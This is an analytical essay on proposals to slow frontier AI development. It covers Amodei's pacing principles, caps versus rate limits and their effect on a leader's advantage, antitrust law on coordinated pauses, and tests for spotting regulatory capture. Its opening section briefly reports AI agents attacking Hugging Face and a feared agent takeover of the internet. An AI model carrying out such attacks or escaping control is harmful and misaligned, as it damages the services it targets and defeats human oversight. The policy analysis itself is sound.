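A legal limit on pace could erase a leading lab's advantage or preserve it, depending largely on whether the law limits how capable models may become or how fast each lab may improve them. Testing and transparency rules mostly leave labs free to develop models as fast as they can. In September 2026, when Anthropic was arguably in the lead, Amodei proposed that frontier labs slow down.

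### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was doing more and more of the work of building better AI (recursive self-improvement), and he feared that this could outrun people's ability to control it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also alarmed him, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

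His plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier lab, with roughly an employee's access. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on progress, with their governments' support. Those governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators.

Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too (Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). He had already said on a podcast in July that AI development might have to slow so that society could prepare, according to Axios. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said development needed to slow down (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the labs their chips, disagreed.

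A lab's support for a limit that applies to every lab is weak evidence of sincerity, as is its support for other industry-wide rules. Anthropic's competitors also had a commercial reason to welcome a rule that might slow the leader.

### The five principles

On 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessments.** A lab would assess the dangers each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
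2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab would have to admit outsiders who check that its safety practices work as described.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A lab would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
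5. **Pacing the frontier.** A lab could not train or deploy a model beyond certain levels of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

Anthropic is itself trying a shorter version of the waiting period. The table's delay estimates come from Lifland, who stresses that they are very uncertain. They assume the legal wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model.

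| | Proposed law | Anthropic's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Length of wait | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could extend it | 14 days |
| Who must wait | Companies at or near the frontier | Anthropic |
| Can the lab drop it? | No | Yes; Anthropic calls it an experiment |
| Delay to full automation of AI research | About 2 months | About 2 weeks |
| Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | About 4 weeks |

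During its 14-day wait, Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work. Lifland thinks the trial is useful practice but wants a wait of more than 90 days. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next large training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, according to Parekh. That pause could cost it more in sales than the other two measures, since its competitors can keep releasing their models.

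### A leader and a follower

Suppose the leading lab's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and a follower's best model scores 70. Each lab gains 5 points a month, so the follower is six months behind. The government could impose a cap, under which no model may score above 110, or a rate limit, under which no lab may gain more than 2 points a month. The table uses these invented figures to show where the two labs would stand eight months later.

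| | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points | Time the follower needs to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 140 | 110 | 30 | 6 months |
| Cap at 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 | None |
| Rate limit of 2 points a month | 116 | 86 | 30 | 15 months |

The cap stops the leader after two months, while the follower keeps improving and catches up in the eighth month. The rate limit leaves the gap at 30 points, but the follower now needs 15 months to cover it instead of six. The leader can therefore sell a better model than its rival for much longer.

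A rate limit does the most damage to a follower that was catching up. If a follower is 30 points behind and can gain 7 points a month to the leader's 5, it would catch up in 15 months without a limit. If the law holds both labs to 2 points a month, it would stay 30 points behind.

However, followers may fall further behind when AI speeds up AI research, because the lab with the best model may improve fastest. Suppose each lab gains 5% a month instead of 5 points. The gap then grows from 30 points to 44 in eight months, and a rate limit that held it at 30 would help the follower. So whether a rate limit protects the leader depends on how the gap would have changed without it, which nobody knows for AI.

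Amodei's waiting period could preserve the leader's head start or erase it, depending on which models it covers. Suppose the wait is 60 days and a follower finishes an equally good model 60 days after the leader. If the wait applies only to models that advance the whole industry's frontier, both labs can start using their models for research on the same day, and the leader loses its head start. If the wait applies to each lab's own best model, the follower must wait another 60 days and stays behind. Amodei would apply the wait to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", which could mean either.

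The capability thresholds in the fifth principle resemble the cap, except that a lab can pass them by becoming safer. Suppose a lab needs six months of safety work to go beyond 110. The leader reaches 110 in month 2 and can move past it in month 8, just as the follower reaches it. If the leader has published its safety methods, the follower may adopt them quickly and stay almost level. But if the leader has kept them secret, the follower may also need six months, which restores the leader's old advantage.

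Lifland would rather limit the computing power that labs use for AI research. Officials could probably count chips more easily than judge whether a model's safety had kept up with its abilities. The effect on competition would again depend on how the limit was set. A limit of 100,000 chips per lab would constrain only the richest labs, whereas a law that halved every lab's research computing would leave their ranking unchanged.

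Like a national licence, an American pacing law would not bind Chinese labs. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A long American slowdown could use up that lead, so Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports. Chinese competition also limits what the leading American labs could gain from a slowdown.

### When competitors agree to slow down

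American labs would risk breaking antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, including agreements to limit output. A promise by rival labs not to develop or release better models looks much like an agreement to limit output.

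The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause:

- If each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them when to pause, they have a better defence. But one lab's failed test could still halt another lab's work.
- If the labs promise one another to pause, a court could condemn the agreement automatically.

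Labs would trust a pause more if it included inspections and penalties for leaving. Felstead points out that these same features would help a court find that the labs had made an agreement.

Safety may not be an adequate defence. A society of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to labs, since an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But a lab that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused, and even a lab that won might spend years in court.

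By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, someone had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Public statements of agreement by chief executives do not prove that they made such a deal.

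### The request for an exemption

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Sacks told the labs to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel", as quoted in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). Critics on the left also criticized the request, which Hanley and Rao called a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

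Calling a coordinated slowdown a cartel is harsh but economically sound. If every leading lab slows down, each can spend less on training and sell its current models for longer before a better one appears, while customers get worse models than they otherwise would. The labs would gain even if their only motive were safety, and an antitrust exemption would remove customers' usual legal protection against such deals.

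A private slowdown would also let outsiders catch up, so its members would have a reason to want the government to restrain outsiders too. Erick Erickson, who wrote the Alpena News column, thinks the most exposed outsider is Meta. He says its open models trail the best closed ones by about four months and would close that gap unless Washington prevented it. A rate limit on Meta could preserve the gap, but a cap would help Meta close it. Erickson also complained that Amodei's September essay ignored product liability. In November, Amodei wrote that liability should remain in full alongside regulation.

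Some proposed exemptions are much narrower. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July that would let labs share information about threats. A lab could then warn its rivals about a new way of misusing models without fear of a lawsuit. That would be useful for safety, but the bill would not let labs agree on how fast to develop AI.

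Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. The Justice Department, for example, can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that reduce competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and its survey was informal, but the experts' reluctance to weaken antitrust law is more notable because the Chamber's members have an interest in lighter regulation.

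Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests are compatible, since a lab might want to coordinate before Congress passes a law. But a lab that is content to let the government set the pace doesn't need a broad exemption. Altman said OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an exemption.

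### Should the leader set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but doesn't think the head of the leading company should design the rules. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei would revise them if they hindered the company. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

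Karpf's most convincing criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to admit their supervisors. An evaluator invited by a lab has no such power. Evaluators are not independent if the lab's funders pay them well, and if the pay is poor, they may hope for a job at the lab, where Karpf has seen entry-level posts advertised at around $400,000. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

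Amodei's November principles partly address this, because the law would require labs to admit evaluators and would let the government block a model. Karpf's claim that every proposal benefits Anthropic is too strong, because a cap would stop the leading lab first. But he is right to worry about who chooses between a cap and a rate limit, since the leader has an obvious reason to prefer the rate limit.

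*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is more favourable to the details. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a lab from lawsuits. His main objection is that Anthropic's own safety standards, which other labs are supposed to copy, are "still woefully inadequate". He adds that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead encourages everyone else to go faster.

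Amodei concedes that a lab that isn't in first place can still pull others towards better practices, though less powerfully. Anthropic's strategy therefore doesn't strictly require it to stay ahead, and the company could accept a pacing law that let the labs behind it catch up.

### What a statute would have to contain

The best reply to the charge that labs would be running a cartel is that Congress could set the pace itself. Felstead explains that this would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. The government could also punish a lab that broke the limit, and voters could replace the politicians who set it.

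But a statute can protect established firms as well as any cartel, as the law behind the airline board did. To avoid a similar result, a pacing law would need at least these terms:

- An agency sets the limits and publishes its reasons. Labs can submit evidence, but they don't negotiate the pace with one another.
- The waiting period applies to models that advance the industry's frontier, so a follower is free to catch up.
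- A lab that passes a safety threshold shares the methods it used, apart from details that would help attackers.
- Evaluators report to the government and get their pay from public money or a common fund, and a lab can't dismiss them.
- Officials may block a model because it is dangerous, but never because they think the market has enough competitors.
- Labs can appeal to a court, and the limits expire unless Congress renews them.
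- Antitrust law still applies to any private deal on prices, customers or release dates.

Some of these terms would burden the leader considerably, especially the duty to share safety methods. That duty could also weaken the leader's incentive to invest in safety, since competitors would benefit from the work. The agency could reduce that problem by paying for some of the research or letting the lab charge a reasonable fee.

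Amodei's principles include government testing and a defined process for blocking models, but Congress would have to settle many of the details that determine who gains. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. The White House, however, has been hostile to the labs' plan, and if Trump vetoed a pacing bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each house to override him. Until a law passes, each lab can lawfully slow down by itself, as Anthropic has begun to do.

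## How can an outsider tell self-binding support from entrenching support?

Outsiders can check how much a rule would burden a lab, which changes the lab asks for, and what it does while the outcome is still open, though they can't observe its motives. Eight questions cover most of these checks. Of five well-known cases, Anthropic's pacing proposal does best on these questions and its leaked draft bill does worst, though much of the evidence is missing. None of the cases gives clear evidence that a lab tried to shut out small competitors.

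### Published scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, one of which tracks their lobbying on safety laws. In the category that includes lobbying, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. That category has ten indicators, and each reviewer decides how much lobbying counts, so Google DeepMind could get a B− even though Google had opposed SB 1047 and belonged to a trade group that opposed Illinois's SB 315.

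The index gives its top grade to companies that push for "stronger safety and accountability standards". A lab that wanted expensive rules to ruin its competitors could earn that grade, so the index is more useful for spotting labs that weaken regulation than labs that use it to keep competitors out. Its reviewers also aren't neutral about regulation. One of the seven founded Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel later attacked Anthropic's draft bill.

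Scorecards can also disagree about basic facts. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) lists OpenAI as an opponent of SB 53, whereas the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records no public stance. Stein-Perlman, who runs the tracking site AI Lab Watch, also counts Anthropic as neutral on the final SB 1047, while the institute describes the company's position as "cautious support". Both were interpreting the same letter from Anthropic to Governor Newsom, so the original is worth reading when a lab's position is heavily qualified.

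Some remedies for capture proposed in the policy literature can also be used to test a lab's support for regulation. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for auditors, wider access to computing and more disclosure of lobbying. A lab's attitude to these remedies is evidence of which kind of support it is giving, because each remedy would reduce the lab's influence or help others compete with it. The other tests come from the economics of costly signals and of raising rivals' costs.

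### What the rule asks, and of whom

An outsider can check whether the rule demands more than the lab already does. If it doesn't, the lab gives up only the freedom to drop its current practices, while less prepared competitors have to catch up. SB 53 did not demand much more. In a press release from the California State Senate, one supporter praised it for "building on AI companies' voluntary commitments". A lab could game this test by postponing a safety practice it had already planned, so that a later law seemed to demand something new.

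One test is whether the rule costs rivals proportionately more than it costs the lab supporting it. The important rivals here are those about to become a threat. A lab could loudly support an exemption for startups with 30 employees while arguing for a threshold just low enough to cover a mid-sized competitor. An outsider should therefore compare the proportionate cost to the smallest company the rule covers with the cost to the lab.

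An outsider can check whether the lab also backs measures that help new companies, such as public computing. A lab that wanted to keep out competitors would have little reason to want taxpayers to pay for those competitors' chips. But a lab can support a small programme without much risk of creating a competitor. At the rental prices used earlier, a $1 million grant buys about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. That would help a university research group, but it wouldn't create a rival to Claude.

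### What the lab does while the outcome is open

An outsider can check whether the lab asked for amendments that would make the bill stricter or looser, since a final endorsement can hide what the lab wanted to change. The Future of Life Institute's *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) noted that Anthropic's concerns about SB 1047 led to changes that "softened key provisions". The institute's 2026 index mentions only that the company shaped the final version.

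A lab could game this test by asking for stricter terms when it is too late to add them. Anthropic asked for more detailed disclosure when it endorsed SB 53, three days after the final Assembly amendments. The request could hardly have changed the bill by then, though Anthropic may have made it earlier in private.

One test is whether a lab's private drafts match its public statements. Stein-Perlman has the impression that AI companies oppose regulation even more in private than in public. But outsiders see only what leaks or what the law forces governments to release. OpenAI's 2022 paper on the EU AI Act and Anthropic's draft bill both became public in these ways. A lab whose papers have stayed private may be no more consistent, and a careful lab can make its requests orally instead of in writing. Legislators could help by publishing the drafts that companies give them. One of Wei and colleagues'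 interviewees suggested requiring disclosure of lobbyists' meetings, but expected this to help only slightly.

An outsider can check whether the lab spent money while it could still affect the result. They also have to look at executives and trade groups, because a lab could endorse a bill and leave the opposition to them. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, according to the Future of Life Institute. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had co-founded the political group Leading the Future, which opposes mandatory testing before release. OpenAI says it does not directly fund such groups. An executive's donation or a trade group's letter is weaker evidence than the lab's own conduct, since colleagues and member companies can disagree.

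Labs can also claim credit for a law after it passes. Amodei wrote in 2026 that Anthropic had helped pass New York's RAISE Act, but in September 2025 Stein-Perlman listed Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, among the bill's critics. New York later brought the law closer to California's, so Anthropic may have had a good reason to change its mind. Even so, a position the lab took publicly before the vote is better evidence than its later account.

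### Who can tighten the rule, and who checks it

One test is whether a federal law sets a minimum that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not. A lab that expects stricter state laws can gain from a ceiling even if the federal law gives it new duties. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the House discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

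Timing also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that Congress could override state laws before the evaluation methods and certified assessors meant to replace them existed. A lab could exploit this gap by supporting strong federal standards that start years after the override. Congress could prevent the gap by leaving state laws in force until the federal system is working.

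An outsider can ask who chooses and pays the evaluators, since an evaluator that depends on a lab for its income has a reason to please it. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked labs about any financial or governance ties to their outside evaluators, and whether those evaluators depended on them commercially.

A lab can formally satisfy this test and still keep its influence. Anthropic's draft barred payments that depended on the result, but a lab could still have hired a more lenient evaluator the next time. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that the labs would fund and whose early tests they would help design. The body would "eventually" write its own tests, but Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* points out that the proposal sets no date. Consulting the labs at first makes sense, because they know their models best. A deadline for independent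 tests would make the arrangement easier to trust.

### The five cases

The table applies the eight tests to OpenAI's support for licensing and to Anthropic's position in the other four cases. "Unknown" marks missing evidence.

| Test | Altman's licences, 2023 | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | Leaked draft, October 2026 | Pacing law, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it demand more than the lab already does? | Yes | Yes, mainly through liability and enforcement | Very little | Yes, on outside evaluation and security | Yes; for example, a wait of 60 to 90 days instead of 14 |
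| Do rivals pay proportionately more? | Unknown; no costs or precise threshold | Small rivals mostly exempt | Small rivals mostly exempt | Mid-sized rivals might | Depends on how the law limits pace |
| Did the lab seek stricter or looser terms? | No bill to amend | Mostly looser, but stricter on liability | Stricter, but after the final amendments | Looser than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators and blocking; stricter on security | No bill to amend |
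| Do private requests match public words? | Poorly; OpenAI had sought lighter duties in the EU | Unknown beyond the published letters | Unknown | Poorly; weaker than the June framework | Unknown |
| Minimum or ceiling? | Unknown | State law | State law | Ceiling on several subjects | Mostly a minimum |
| Who chooses and pays evaluators? | Unknown | The lab would hire its auditor | No outside evaluation required | The lab may do both | Government or licensed testers; payment unsettled |
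| Did the lab spend money while the outcome was open? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | $20 million to a campaign group, but not for this draft | Delayed its own models; campaign spending unknown |
| Does the lab also help entrants? | Unknown in 2023; backed a bill on researchers' computing in 2024 | Opposed a clause on uniform prices; view of the planned public cluster unknown | Proposed an early revenue exemption, by its own account | Unknown | Spares companies far from the frontier; view of public computing unknown |

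Altman's proposal is hard to judge because he described an idea rather than a bill. OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is the clearest evidence about it. That lobbying makes the request for licences look less sincere, but it doesn't show that OpenAI wanted to exclude anyone.

Anthropic's draft does badly mainly on the tests for weak regulation, not the tests for barriers to entry. SB 53 is nearly the opposite of what a lab seeking a barrier would want, because complying with it costs little and small companies are exempt from most of its duties. But those features also meant that Anthropic gave up little by endorsing it.

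The good answers for the pacing proposal are based on principles that Congress has not yet turned into a bill. Anthropic's June framework would also have done well on several of these tests before its draft bill leaked. The amendments Anthropic seeks once Congress starts writing a bill will be better evidence than the principles.

### How far should one endorsement move an undecided reader?

Suppose a reader thinks a lab is equally likely to care mainly about safety or mainly about profit, and the lab then endorses a mild transparency bill. In this invented example, 80% of safety-motivated labs would endorse such a bill. So would 50% of profit-motivated labs, because it requires little of them and earns goodwill.

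If 80 of 100 safety-motivated labs and 50 of 100 profit-motivated labs endorse the bill, the chance that an endorsing lab is safety-motivated is 80 ÷ (80 + 50), or about 62%. The table adds two other observations, also with invented figures.

| What the lab does | Safety-motivated labs that would do it | Profit-motivated labs that would do it | Reader's new probability that the lab is safety-motivated |
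|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the mild bill | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Declines to endorse it | 20% | 50% | 29% |
| Accepts a costly limit mainly on itself | 40% | 10% | 80% |

Endorsing the bill raises the reader's estimate that a lab is safety-motivated by only 12 percentage points. Declining to endorse it lowers the estimate by more, because few safety-motivated labs would pass up something so easy. Accepting the burdensome limit is the most informative action, even though most safety-motivated labs wouldn't do it. How informative an action is depends on how much more often one kind of lab would take it than the other.

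Adding up several such signals can overstate the evidence. Suppose the lab endorses the bill, asks for a stricter amendment, donates to a campaign for AI safety and backs public computing, and each act has the same 80% and 50% figures. If the acts were independent, all four together would raise the reader's probability to 87%.

But all four could have the same cause. The lab's public-relations team may have arranged them because it decided that looking responsible would help the lab recruit staff. If every lab that does one of these things does all four, the last three provide no further evidence and the probability stays at 62%. Real cases fall somewhere between this and full independence.

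The same caution applies to bad signs. Anthropic's leaked draft does poorly on three counts: its evaluators, its limits on state law and its departure from the company's public framework. But Amodei says he had not read the draft, and if haste or carelessness explains one of these faults, it may explain the others. The three are therefore better counted as one substantial piece of evidence. Independent evidence would come from a different decision at another time, such as how Anthropic lobbies on the next state bill.

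### Can a sincere lab still capture regulation?

On the *All-In* podcast on 27 March 2026, David Sacks said that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell AI chips. According to MRC Free Speech America, a conservative advocacy site, he said Anthropic's reasons might be ideological. "Regardless, I do think it is a form of regulatory capture," he said, because the requirement would help big companies and create barriers newcomers could not overcome.

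Sacks is right that sincerity doesn't rule out capture, because Wei and colleagues define capture by its outcome rather than by anyone's intent. The R Street Institute also accepts that many AI safety advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" but expects companies to benefit from their campaigns.

However, a rule that creates a barrier to entry is not necessarily regulatory capture. Sacks would also have to show that an AI permit would harm competition more than it protected the public. Amodei seems to accept that a rule should be judged by its effects. In August he wrote that the result "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", as Kahn reports.

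People who allege capture can have interests of their own. The LessWrong post *Reverse regulatory capture* uses its title to name the tactic of alleging capture to defeat a rule. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, believes that some large companies exaggerate AI's dangers to get rules that lock out smaller competitors. But Mistral's co-founder Cédric O, a former French official, had lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company, according to Wei and colleagues. Mensch could still be right about his larger competitors.

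An outsider who looks only for barriers would also miss much of the industry's influence. AI Accountability Lab found that the dominant arguments in the press reports it collected were that "regulation stifles innovation" and that rules are "red tape", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Companies usually make these arguments to loosen rules.

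For a legislator voting on a finished bill, the motives of its backers hardly matter, because the same text will have the same effects whoever asked for it. Motive is at most a clue to effects that legislators might have missed. A lab knows its own costs better than they do, so if it is unusually keen on an obscure clause, they should reread that clause.

Motive matters much more when a rule leaves important choices to the lab. Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework, so a lab that cares about safety may write a demanding one while another writes something vague. Voluntary promises depend even more on what a lab wants. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. A lab's motives also help to predict which changes it will seek when a law comes up for revision, and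 to judge how far officials can trust a warning they can't check.

Those predictions can go out of date when a lab changes its leaders or needs more money from investors. Lawmakers can rely on them less if they write minimum standards into law and pay for their own experts. In December 2026, Amodei said Anthropic could help lawmakers assess AI bills with a framework based on the company's principles, according to EconoTimes. Lawmakers could learn from such a framework, but they would also need advice from someone with no stake in the bills.
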